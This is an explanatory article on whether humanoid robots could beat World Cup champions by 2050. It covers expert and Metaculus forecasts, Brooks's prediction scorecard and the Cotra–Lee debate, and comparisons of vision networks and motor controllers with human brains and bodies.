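The robot in the second row, Honor's Lightning, ran at an average pace that would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance. It ran on a separate track and fell near the end, so it did not win exactly the race the question described, but human runners would be very unlikely to win that race now. The 2016 researchers' forecast was therefore about right. The 2022 researchers' forecast was about six years too late, despite six more years of evidence.

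The 2016 forecast for laundry was at least four years too early. In July 2026, Sunday's robot took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, while a practised shop worker needs well under a minute. The later forecast of 2027 could still be right, but only if robots become several times faster within a year.

The 2016 respondents expected robots to achieve the laundry task about six years before the running task, although cloth is much harder to simulate than running.

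### Forecasts that recede

When Alexander scored the 2016 survey, he found that six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast and six later. The researchers seemed to have no bias towards optimism or pessimism, and they had correctly forecast 2023 as the year AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay.

The 2022 survey did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had happened earlier than forecast and none on time or late. Some had happened before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the typical respondent in 2022 thought AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

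Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had no real model of when machines would manage a task. They chose a number of years that sounded right for its difficulty, and people would choose much the same number in any year. The forecasts for the race fit this well, with a median of ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. Laundry was five or six years away in 2016 and five in 2022. Across all 32 tasks, the median forecast moved three years later over those six years, halfway between staying fixed and receding as fast as time passed. Moravec's dates for robots like lizards and people receded in the same way.

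If this is right, the 2016 survey's good record was partly luck, because people who habitually answer "about ten years" will seem accurate about anything that takes about ten years. Alexander also found almost no correlation (about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement) between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. That weakens the case for trusting the surveys' ranking of tasks even when their dates are wrong.

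Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, the forecast for the 5-kilometre race also moved about three years earlier, while the laundry forecast hardly changed. ChatGPT is a text program and has nothing to do with running, so general optimism about AI may have shifted the race forecast. The shift may also be due to chance, since Grace and colleagues tested about 40 such changes, and one or two would pass the usual statistical test by luck.

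### How the question changes the date

Half of the respondents in each survey estimated when an event would reach a given chance of happening. The others estimated the chance that it would happen within a given period, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. Both formats collect the same information, so a consistent person would give matching answers. In 2023 the first group put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2040, while the second group's date was 2057.

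RoboCup's 2050 deadline falls between those two dates. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues average the two answers and report 2047. Because those answers disagree, 2047 is not a precise estimate.

Answers differed more when the researchers asked about jobs. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

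Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggest several explanations for why respondents gave a later date for occupations than for tasks. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have taken the occupations question to ask when employers would actually use the machines. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and only the occupations question followed a list of specific jobs. Nobody has tested which of these matters most. If the first is the main one, then the 2047 date for tasks is largely a forecast about work on a computer, and the researchers expected machines to match people physically much later.

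The date for all tasks was stable before ChatGPT, at 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. A separate survey from late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022), also gave 2060. Most respondents in these surveys worked on machine learning and might have known little about motors and hands, but expertise in robots made little difference in a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Roboticists gave a median of 2065 for almost the same question, and other AI experts gave 2061.

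Forecasts in the 2016 survey differed widely depending on where respondents had studied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. The Asian group also expected that machines could replace shop assistants in 10 years, compared with 20 for the North American group. Such large gaps between equally qualified groups suggest that the technical evidence did little to settle the question.

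### Single skills and whole jobs

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for all three jobs were later. The date for replacing AI researchers, who work mostly on computers, moved earlier.

The 2023 respondents also forecast that machines would be able to wire a new house in 17 years, by 2040, given a one-sentence instruction and the information a human electrician would have. Of the six tasks they expected to take more than ten years, this was the only physical one. Two of the others were proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals (22 years) and solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (27 years). In November 2026, three years after the survey, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize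 problems, as Digi24 reported. The survey's wording ruled out human help, so the proof may not strictly meet the milestone, but it came so far ahead of the forecast date that the respondents look much too cautious about mathematics.

The same respondents named an existing job that they thought would be among the last that machines could do. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sport (39). Construction and repair were not in the top five. People who work in computing may find it easier to see what is hard about their own jobs than what is hard about an electrician's.

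Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of machines showing a skill long before they could do the whole job. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen should have come true by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had. Waymo, Google's sister company, carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, but remote staff help its cars when they get stuck.

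A forecast of when robots will match human drivers will come out too early if it is based on ordinary days, because the job also includes rare ones. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day. The cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent staff requests for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

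This applies to soccer as well. Running, kicking and getting up are separate skills, and robots have acquired some of them sooner than researchers expected. Playing 90 minutes against professionals is closer to a job, because a team has to cope with whatever its opponents try, and good opponents will look for a weakness that shows up once in every hundred situations.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. After eight years he judged that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him a pessimist.

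| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's comment by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | No earlier than 2025 | Nobody has shown one |
| A laboratory robot that finds its way around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | No earlier than 2026 | Nobody has shown one |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Only single-task demonstrations |
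| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Very slow progress, except in suction grippers |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a large US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this, but people help it remotely |

Most of these predictions have the form "no earlier than", so only an early arrival can prove them wrong. If dexterous hands came in 2090, "no earlier than 2030" would still be true. Brooks holds himself to a stricter standard and calls himself too optimistic when the year passes and nothing has happened. Even so, his scorecard is better evidence that forecasts of rapid progress fail than that his own dates are accurate.

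Brooks also grades his own predictions, and the grade for the taxi prediction depends on what counts as driverless. If a car with no driver and occasional remote help counts, Waymo beat his date by about eight years. Brooks says it doesn't count, because in 2018 people understood the term to mean that nobody would help. Both readings are reasonable, and the difference between them is as large as most of the forecasting errors in the surveys.

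In 2025 Brooks added new predictions that run to the start of 2036. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands", and another is that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be near people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems. The first will be hard to score, because "pathetic" has no agreed threshold. The second counts against the 2050 goal, since a World Cup-winning team will not play against robots that are dangerous to stand beside. But Brooks allows for new mechanical systems, and his deadline is 14 years before 2050.

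Some of his criticisms of the robots of January 2026 were already too harsh or soon became so. He said companies' humanoids could not get up after a fall and had batteries that lasted minutes. But robots in the 2025 Beijing matches had often got up after falling, and typical battery life by late 2026 was two to four hours. His claim that humanoids had shown no practical work also looks dated, since they now plug in connectors at a battery factory. None of this affects his main argument about hands, but it suggests that someone who has watched fifty years of exaggeration may discount real progress too.

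### Cotra and Lee on robots that need no people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, debated Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI. They discussed when AI would become self-sufficient, meaning that if everyone died, AI systems and robots could run the mines, factories and power plants and keep growing in number. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

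They disagreed mainly about whether software or hardware holds robots back. Cotra thinks existing robot bodies, like existing cars, could do far more with better software. Companies already build humanoids by the thousand, so if software is the main obstacle and production keeps doubling, the number of humanoids could rise quickly. She also expects physical tasks to follow the same path as written ones. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, and then a single kind of model, trained on a very broad range of text, learned to write essays, converse and code at about the same time.

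Lee thinks robots' hands, balance, energy use and durability all fall well short of the human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts. His example is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that drives along pavements at four miles an hour. It worked well when he wrote about it six years earlier, and he expected to see it everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He sees a similar pattern in Waymo, which took years to go from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%, and nobody could have predicted how many years from the first 99%.

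Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs while people do the rest. He would count a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, because they could do the rest too. Cotra would look for better hands, higher production and robots that cope with unfamiliar surroundings, and would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stalled. Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026 is the kind of progress she had in mind, but its 56% success rate is far below what Lee requires.

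Neither Cotra nor Lee gave a date for soccer, and their forecasts can't be converted directly into one. Cotra's ten-year forecast allows for the possibility that superintelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines and needs no humanoids. Lee's 50 years include 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or more affordable robots. Subtracting those years from his median puts the prototype at around 2056 to 2066.

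A soccer team needs only a couple of dozen robots, which can be very expensive and can be repaired after every match, so Lee's objections about cost and repair hardly apply to the 2050 goal. Soccer also requires only some of a person's abilities. His reasoning therefore allows an earlier date for soccer than for his prototype, though his point about the last 1% of situations still applies in full.

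### Forecasting platforms on soccer

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, which found that Metaculus forecasts did much better than a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. On the 56 questions about AI, the improvement was about 70% as large. But most questions on the site are about events a month or a year away, so this record doesn't help much in judging a forecast about the 2040s.

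The most relevant question is Metaculus' *When will robots win a game of association football (soccer) against professional human players?* (2023). In late 2024 the median forecast was 2048. By May 2025 it was December 2044, with a 25% chance of a win before July 2036 and a 25% chance of one after July 2058. Nine people had made forecasts.

The median of nine forecasts is roughly the fifth in date order. If two more people joined and both expected an earlier win, the median could move to the fourth. One or two people could therefore have caused the four-year shift between late 2024 and May 2025, so it is not good evidence that informed opinion changed.

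The median is also a rough guide to what a larger group would say. If the nine were a random sample of knowledgeable forecasters, the whole group's median would have about a 96% chance of falling between their second-earliest and second-latest dates. Forecasters can be as far apart as Cotra and Lee, so that range could cover several decades. The nine are not a random sample, though, because they chose to answer a question about robot soccer. They also have little reason to keep their answers up to date, because the question stays open until 2150 and they may not receive a score for decades.

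So the 2044 figure deserves about as much weight as the opinion of a few interested, numerate people. It shows that such people do not find the 2050 goal absurd, but it is not strong enough evidence to prefer 2044 to 2035 or 2060.

The forecasts are at least consistent with one another. The nine gave about a 59% chance of a win against professionals by 2050, interpolating between their median and later quartile. Metaculus showed 55% at the same time for a separate question, whether RoboCup would announce such a win before 2050. Both questions are easier than the real goal of beating the world champions, because professionals include players far below World Cup standard. If these forecasts are right, the chance of reaching that goal by 2050 is below 55%.

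Forecasters on the same site expected general AI much sooner. According to Grace and colleagues, the site's median forecast for its arrival was 2039 in 2023, but by 2025 it had moved up to 2031. The comparison is uneven because the general AI question drew thousands of forecasts and the soccer question far fewer, but it suggests that forecasters expect robots to beat soccer professionals more than a decade after AI matches people at most mental work.

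A penalty shootout is a much smaller challenge than a match. Metaculus' *Will an anthropomorphic robot with artificial intelligence win in a football (soccer) penalty shootout* asks about a win against a professional before 2035. In September 2026, its 39 forecasters put the chance at 55%, down from 75% in May 2025. If the chance of a win in any given year had stayed the same, the shorter time left would have lowered the forecast only to about 70%.

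The rest of the fall is odd, because robots improved a great deal over those 16 months, and one robot model now kicks as hard as a professional. The forecast had moved by 7 percentage points in a single week, so part of the change may be noise. Forecasters may also have thought harder about everything the shootout requires. Somebody must organise it, a professional must agree to take part, and the robot must save penalties as well as score them.

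## Comparing artificial vision and movement control with the human brain and body

A robot could win a penalty shootout even if it saw the ball and swung its leg differently from a person. To find out whether machines that see or move well also work like people, researchers compare the machines' mistakes with people's and the machines' internal activity with brain recordings. They have done much more of this for vision than for movement.

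### Scoring a network against a brain

A neural network for vision passes an image through many layers of simple units, each of which produces a number. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain important for recognising objects. Nobody had trained the networks to resemble a brain, so the finding raised hopes that better computer vision would also explain biological vision.

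Brain-Score, a public scoreboard for such comparisons, began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe how it scores a network against the inferotemporal cortex:

1. Researchers show the network 2,560 images for which they already have recordings from 168 electrodes in monkeys' brains.
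2. For 90% of the images, they fit a formula that predicts each electrode's signal as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units.
3. They use the formula to predict the signals for the other 10% and measure how closely the predictions correlate with the recordings. They repeat this ten times.
4. They divide the result by the highest score the recordings allow, so a perfect network would score 1.

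A network can predict brain responses well without working like a brain, because it has many units and the formula that relates them to those responses can weight them in whatever way fits best. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that a network with random, untrained connections sometimes predicted human brain responses about as accurately as a trained one. The two networks differed in which aspects of the responses they predicted well, but a single score doesn't show this difference.

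### Comparing mistakes

Researchers can also compare a network with people by its errors. If both get 80% of images right but fail on different images, they are probably not recognising objects in the same way. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure of this, error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It uses the formula

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

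Here, two observers agree on an image if both are right about it or both are wrong. If a person and a network each get 80% of images right and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If they agree on 84% instead, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proved that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce that much agreement. So a κ of 0.5 is what you would expect if the network copied half of the person's answers and worked out the rest independently.

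The measure is uninformative when the images are too easy. If the network is always right, κ is zero however well the person performs, because there are no network errors to compare with the person's. Researchers therefore blur the images, fade them or cover them with noise. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks on images distorted in 17 ways and found that people agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people.

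Klein and colleagues re-analysed those results and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real. Part of the gap may come from the method, because pairs of people were closer in accuracy than person-network pairs, and a mismatch in accuracy lowers the highest κ a pair can reach. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because each network's margin of error overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score's version of the test, any network ranked second to tenth could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, while the 2021 study used 160 to 640 in each condition.

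Comparisons are also difficult because a given amount of blur may not be as hard for people as the same amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted 65 kinds and levels of distortion by how much they reduced people's accuracy, then compared networks with people within groups of similar difficulty. No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Networks trained on both images and text were the most consistently humanlike.

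On moderately hard images, though, several networks made mistakes similar to people's. When a network and a person were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Those networks may differ from people more in which images they get wrong than in which wrong answers they give. Only four people saw each kind of distorted image, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Accuracy beyond the human level

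For several years, neural networks that recognised objects better also predicted the responses of biological neurons better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend ended at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

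They then tested hundreds of networks on a version of ImageNet that people had also been tested on. About 30% of the networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate, but these were poor models of monkeys' neurons. One network that beat people, released in 2023, matched the inferotemporal cortex only as well as a much less accurate one from 2019.

The likely reason is that the best networks use different clues from people to recognise objects. Linsley and colleagues used an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that mattered most for recognising the object. They compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest network accounted for about half of the variation in people's maps, and more accurate networks matched people much less well. Some relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks. When the researchers trained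 networks to use the same parts of the picture as people, the networks made more humanlike errors and predicted the activity of neurons better. So the divergence can be avoided, but ordinary training for accuracy no longer prevents it.

Those networks differed in many ways besides accuracy, such as design and training data, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves and changing one thing at a time, such as a network's size or the number of images. The match with neurons levelled off rather than falling. The curve they fitted approaches 0.48, less than half the maximum score, however much computing goes into training.

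The match with primates' behaviour kept improving. This score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do, and the fitted curve is

score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

where C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations. In principle the score approaches a perfect 1, but the exponent is so small that halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing. The practical conclusion is therefore less hopeful than the curve suggests. It also describes a network that makes the same mistakes as a primate while its units become no more like the primate's neurons.

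### Whether size still helps

Larger vision networks were slightly more brain-like in a study by Meta's AI laboratory. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from photographs without labels, and compared them with brain scans of eight people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs. As the network grew more than 50-fold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion adjustable connections, its average correlation with brain activity rose by about 11%, from 0.096 to 0.107.

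The gain was greatest in areas far from where signals from the eye first reach the cortex, including parts of the frontal lobe. The early visual areas hardly benefited. This partly reconciles the result with Gokce and Schrimpf's, whose neural scores cover only the visual areas that lead to object recognition. Training mattered much more than size, and raised the average correlation for the largest DINOv3 network from 0.03 to 0.09. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also became more brain-like than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells.

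A network's design may also matter more than its size. *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (2026) compared electrical signals recorded from people's scalps with networks that handle both images and text. The match depended more on a network's design than on its number of connections.

Differences as small as those between the DINOv3 networks are hard to interpret, because very different networks can get nearly the same score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. Several networks that differed in design, training data and task tied for the best match. In most visual areas, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

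Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. An area of one person's visual cortex resembles some areas of another person's cortex more than others, and this pattern is very similar across pairs of people. A network layer that works like a given area should show the same pattern. Even the top-ranked networks often did not, and networks that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply on this test. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a good ordinary score may be enough for predicting brain activity alone, but that claiming a network computes in the same way as the brain requires stronger evidence.

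Networks that predict what will happen next may be more like the parts of the brain that interpret a scene. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that a video network's activity best matched early visual areas when it reconstructed frames it had already received, and higher areas when it generated future frames. Such prediction would be useful to a soccer player, who has to judge where the ball is going. But few studies of this kind involve people acting on what they see, and the people in brain scanners lie still and watch.

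### Bodies driven by muscles

Researchers can study movement by giving a simulated body muscles instead of motors. A robot's motor can turn a joint in either direction, but a muscle can only pull, so a joint needs muscles on opposite sides. A muscle's force also builds up gradually after the signal, and many combinations of muscles produce the same movement. Controlling such a body is therefore more like the problem the nervous system solves.

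MyoChallenge is a yearly contest to control muscle-driven bodies in MyoSuite, a free simulator. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how these bodies have become more complex.

| Year | Simulated body | Muscles | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hand | 39 | Turn a die; roll two balls in the palm |
| 2023 | Arm and hand | 63 | Pick up and move objects |
| 2023 | Legs | 80 | Play a game of tag |
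| 2024 | Arm, working with a robotic prosthetic arm | 63 | Pass an object between the two |
| 2024 | Legs, one with a prosthesis | 54 | Walk over uneven ground |
| 2025 | Arm and torso | 273 | Return table tennis balls |
| 2025 | Legs and torso | 290 | Take soccer penalties |

By comparison, the humanoid that Huang and colleagues trained to sprint had 17 joints, each with its own motor.

Standard reinforcement learning failed at both 2025 tasks, table tennis and soccer. After 10 million steps of practice, the best standard table tennis controller returned 2% of balls, and none of the soccer controllers could stand up. The 69 teams did much better at table tennis than at soccer. The team ActingAI returned every ball under fixed conditions and won with 64% when the balls varied, while another team fell from 96% to 1%.

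In soccer, only one team, Servette MyoClub, scored. Its simulated player scored every penalty under fixed conditions and 32% when the conditions varied. It walked slowly to the ball and gave it a small kick. The organisers had left out its arms to reduce the number of muscles. Training the controller for the fixed conditions took about 14 days.

The winning teams succeeded partly by simplifying muscle control. ActingAI's network used 32 numbers to set target joint angles, and fixed equations converted those into signals for all 273 muscles, so the learned part did much the same job as a robot's controller. BioSyn, which came second, was closer to biology. It used separate subnetworks for the hand, arm, torso and pelvis because different regions of the brain's motor cortex control different body parts.

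Muscle use also varied greatly among teams that played about equally well. ActingAI returned 64% of balls and LNSGroup 61%, but LNSGroup used more than six times as much effort, which the contest measured from how strongly the muscles were activated. At most one of those controllers can be using its muscles as people do, and success at table tennis doesn't show which, if either, does.

To find out whether simulated players use their muscles as people do, researchers would have to compare the simulated muscle signals with recordings from people's muscles. The contest ranked teams only on success and effort. Servette MyoClub's player probably walked like a person, because the team built it from KINESIS, a controller that had learned by copying 1.8 hours of recorded human walking and similar movement. But those recordings show where the limbs went, not which muscles moved them, so the player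 could still have used its muscles differently.

Wang, Tan and colleagues point out that muscle activity is hard to measure in people during fast, intense movement, which is when measurements would be most useful for sport. The simulated body's tendons are perfectly stiff, so even an ideal controller could not reproduce how people use tendon recoil when kicking and running.

### Moving with delayed senses

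The leading theory of how people control movement is optimal feedback control, which Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan set out in 2002. It starts from the fact that the brain never knows exactly what the body is doing now. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* reports that visual signals reach the first visual area of the cortex after about 30 milliseconds and the parietal cortex, which helps guide movement, after about 80. Signals from the limbs also arrive late, mainly because nerves are slow. The delay in reflexes for walking and running ranges from about 10 milliseconds in a shrew to about 100 in an elephant.

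*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, describes a theory that divides movement control into estimating the body's current state and choosing the next command. The brain is thought to make this estimate with a forward model, which predicts the result of each command before sensory feedback arrives.

A simplified example shows why prediction helps. Suppose a player has to move a foot 30 centimetres to stop a ball, but sees the foot's position 100 milliseconds late. Every 50 milliseconds, the player moves the foot by half the distance that seems to remain. A player without a forward model judges that distance from the delayed view alone, while a player with one also counts the movements already commanded but not yet visible.

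| Time (milliseconds) | Foot position without a forward model (cm) | Foot position with a forward model (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 200 | 52.5 | 28.1 |
| 300 | 45 | 29.5 |
| 400 | 22.5 | 29.9 |
| 500 | 13.1 | 30.0 |

Without a forward model, the foot reaches the right place after 100 milliseconds, but the player still sees it at the start and keeps pushing. The foot overshoots by more than 20 centimetres, then swings back too far. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes the same overshoot in a hand reaching for a target. With a forward model, the foot moves smoothly to the ball. A real foot also has momentum, which makes overshooting easier.

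A forward model can't predict a shove from a defender, so the brain also has to compare its prediction with delayed signals from the senses and correct its estimate. *Priors Engaged in Long-Latency Responses to Mechanical Perturbations Suggest a Rapid Update* tested this in simulation, with a controller that held a joint at a fixed angle and received sensory signals 60 milliseconds late. When the controller ignored the delay, it could still make steady reaching movements, but it tended to become unstable when something pushed the joint. Relying less on the sensory signals made it stable again, but its corrections were slower than people's.

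The theory is "optimal" because it assumes that the brain chooses commands to minimise some quantity, such as the error at the target plus the effort of the movement. Correcting an error takes effort, so the best strategy is to correct only errors that would affect the result. In a kick, the foot's position when it meets the ball matters a lot, but a small change in the path of the backswing may not matter at all. A good player's backswing should therefore vary more from kick to kick than the foot's position at contact.

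### A virtual rat

Researchers at Harvard and DeepMind tested some of these ideas by building a simulated rat. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues used six cameras to film rats moving freely in an arena while electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex or the striatum, a deep brain region also involved in movement. They collected 607 hours of recordings.

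They then used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to make the simulated rat copy the real ones. At each moment, a network received the current state of the simulated body and the positions the real rat would reach over the next fraction of a second. It had to produce the forces at 38 joints that would get the body there. Engineers call this an inverse dynamics model because it works backwards from the desired movement to the forces needed. A forward model instead predicts the movement that a command will produce. The networks learned to copy walking, rearing and grooming, including movements that were not in their training examples.

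Next, the researchers tried to predict when each real neuron would fire. The network's activity predicted this better than any feature of the real rat's movement did, including joint angles, speeds and forces. It did so even though the simulated rat moved slightly differently from the real one.

As with vision models, a large network may match neurons only because it offers many signals to choose from. Aldarondo and colleagues partly answered this objection by training other networks to act as forward models or simply to forecast the movement. Neither predicted the neurons as well as the inverse dynamics model. This is not evidence against forward models in the brain, because many researchers place them in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the team did not record.

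The rats' neural activity also seemed to reflect the physics of their bodies. When the researchers made the simulated body much lighter or heavier, or changed the weight of its head, the networks often copied the rats' movements less well and predicted their neural activity less accurately.

The study also supports the idea that the brain corrects only errors that matter. The networks contained random variation, and training reduced the variation that would spoil the current movement. When the researchers spread the variation evenly or reversed its pattern, the simulated rat copied movements less accurately and failed more often. The variation in the real rats' neurons changed between behaviours in a similar way.

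Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that a bug had left many neurons out of their published analysis. They raised the totals to 2,654 neurons in the striatum and 1,177 in the motor cortex, and said the conclusions did not change.

The simulated rat had motors at its joints instead of muscles, so a model can resemble a brain's activity without copying the body in full detail. Its input always included the real rat's next movements, so the result is about how a brain turns an intended movement into forces, not how an animal chooses where to go. The networks that copied the rats' movements best also had the activity most like the rats'. Better vision networks also used to have more brain-like activity, but that stopped once they became very accurate, so the trend may not hold for controllers that move better than animals do.

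### Where robot controllers resemble the theory

Reinforcement learning and optimal feedback control, a theory of human movement, pose nearly the same problem. Reinforcement learning trains a robot to maximise a total reward, and optimal feedback control assumes that the brain minimises a total cost. Engineers who reward goals and penalise falls and jerky movements define a cost much like those that theorists propose for people.

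Robots also have to estimate the current situation from delayed information. The Booster T1 soccer robot received its camera readings with about the same delay as people have when they use vision to guide a movement. Its controller learned to estimate the ball's current position from those readings, which is state estimation as the theory describes it. But the researchers trained the controller to estimate the current situation, not to predict the effect of its next command, so it may or may not contain anything like a forward model.

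Activity in a robot's controller can also resemble activity in a brain. *Oscillating latent dynamics in robot systems during walking and reaching* reports that a controller trained for walking developed rhythms like those in a monkey's motor cortex, and that the same rhythms could drive a robot arm to reach for something. Rhythms are unsurprising in a walking controller because walking is rhythmic. The resemblance during reaching, which is not rhythmic, is more interesting, though the researchers call it a broad analogy.

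Shoving a player in the middle of a kick would be a better test. If a person and a robot both use optimal feedback control with similar cost functions, they should correct errors that would send the ball wide and ignore harmless ones. Robot soccer researchers already shove their robots in training, so they would mainly need to record which errors each player corrects and how soon.

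## What a robot victory would show about the difficulty of modelling humans

If a team of humanoid robots beat the World Cup winners in 2050, machines would have performed as well as some of the best players in the world in at least one game. Scientists might still know little about how those players' brains and bodies work, and the robots might have won without predicting what any particular player would do.

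### What a win would prove about ability

A win would matter most if seeing and moving take up most of the brain, as Moravec's account of evolution suggests. The cerebellum, best known for helping to control movement, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. If a machine equals people at what most of the brain does, engineers have arguably reproduced most of human ability, and the rest should be a smaller job. Computers already play chess better than people and have begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. If robots also won at soccer, few human abilities would still look out of reach for machines.

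One problem with this argument is that soccer uses only part of human seeing and moving. An outfield player never has to find a key in a pocket or notice that a plate is slipping. Another problem is that a team can win through one large advantage without equalling its opponents at everything else. Suppose a robot striker runs at 10.6 metres per second, the average speed of the robot that won the 1,500 metres in Beijing, and a fast human defender runs at 9. If they start level and chase a ball 40 metres away, the robot arrives about 6 metres ahead. A robot team could win by repeatedly playing long passes over the defence, without reading the game well. Its engineers would have shown that they can build a fast runner that controls a ball reasonably well.

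Extra senses could have a similar effect. If eleven robots combined their camera images by radio, each could know where all 22 players were, while the human players would have to keep looking over their shoulders. A win under agreed limits on speed, strength and communication would be better evidence that robots had matched human soccer skill.

Chess shows that a machine can beat people at a game without teaching us much about them. McCarthy (1989) recalled that the Soviet scientist A. S. Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that biologists used to work out much of genetics. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had rarely pursued scientific aims and had turned the work into a sport and a business. The program Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster, but it did millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov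 eight years later, McCarthy's review *AI as Sport* (1997) described the result as the end of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event. Daniel Polani, who manages a RoboCup team, told Vice's Motherboard (2015) that chess had been disappointing because it taught people nothing about the nature of AI.

Chess did teach something about human thought when researchers studied how people play. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes McCarthy on the computer scientist Barbara Liskov, who examined how chess books teach players to win certain endgames. The books give the reader a way to tell whether one position improves on another, rather than a procedure to follow. McCarthy thought such comparisons were an important part of human intelligence, and a program that only searches millions of positions does not reveal them.

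People can also dismiss a victory too quickly. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted telling students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players. After Deep Blue won, many people rushed to say this had no bearing on AI. IBM's own web pages claimed that Deep Blue did not use AI. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, called that claim inaccurate and an example of a widespread habit. A soccer win would probably bring the same reaction, so it would help if people wrote down beforehand what they thought it would prove.

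### One result from many mechanisms

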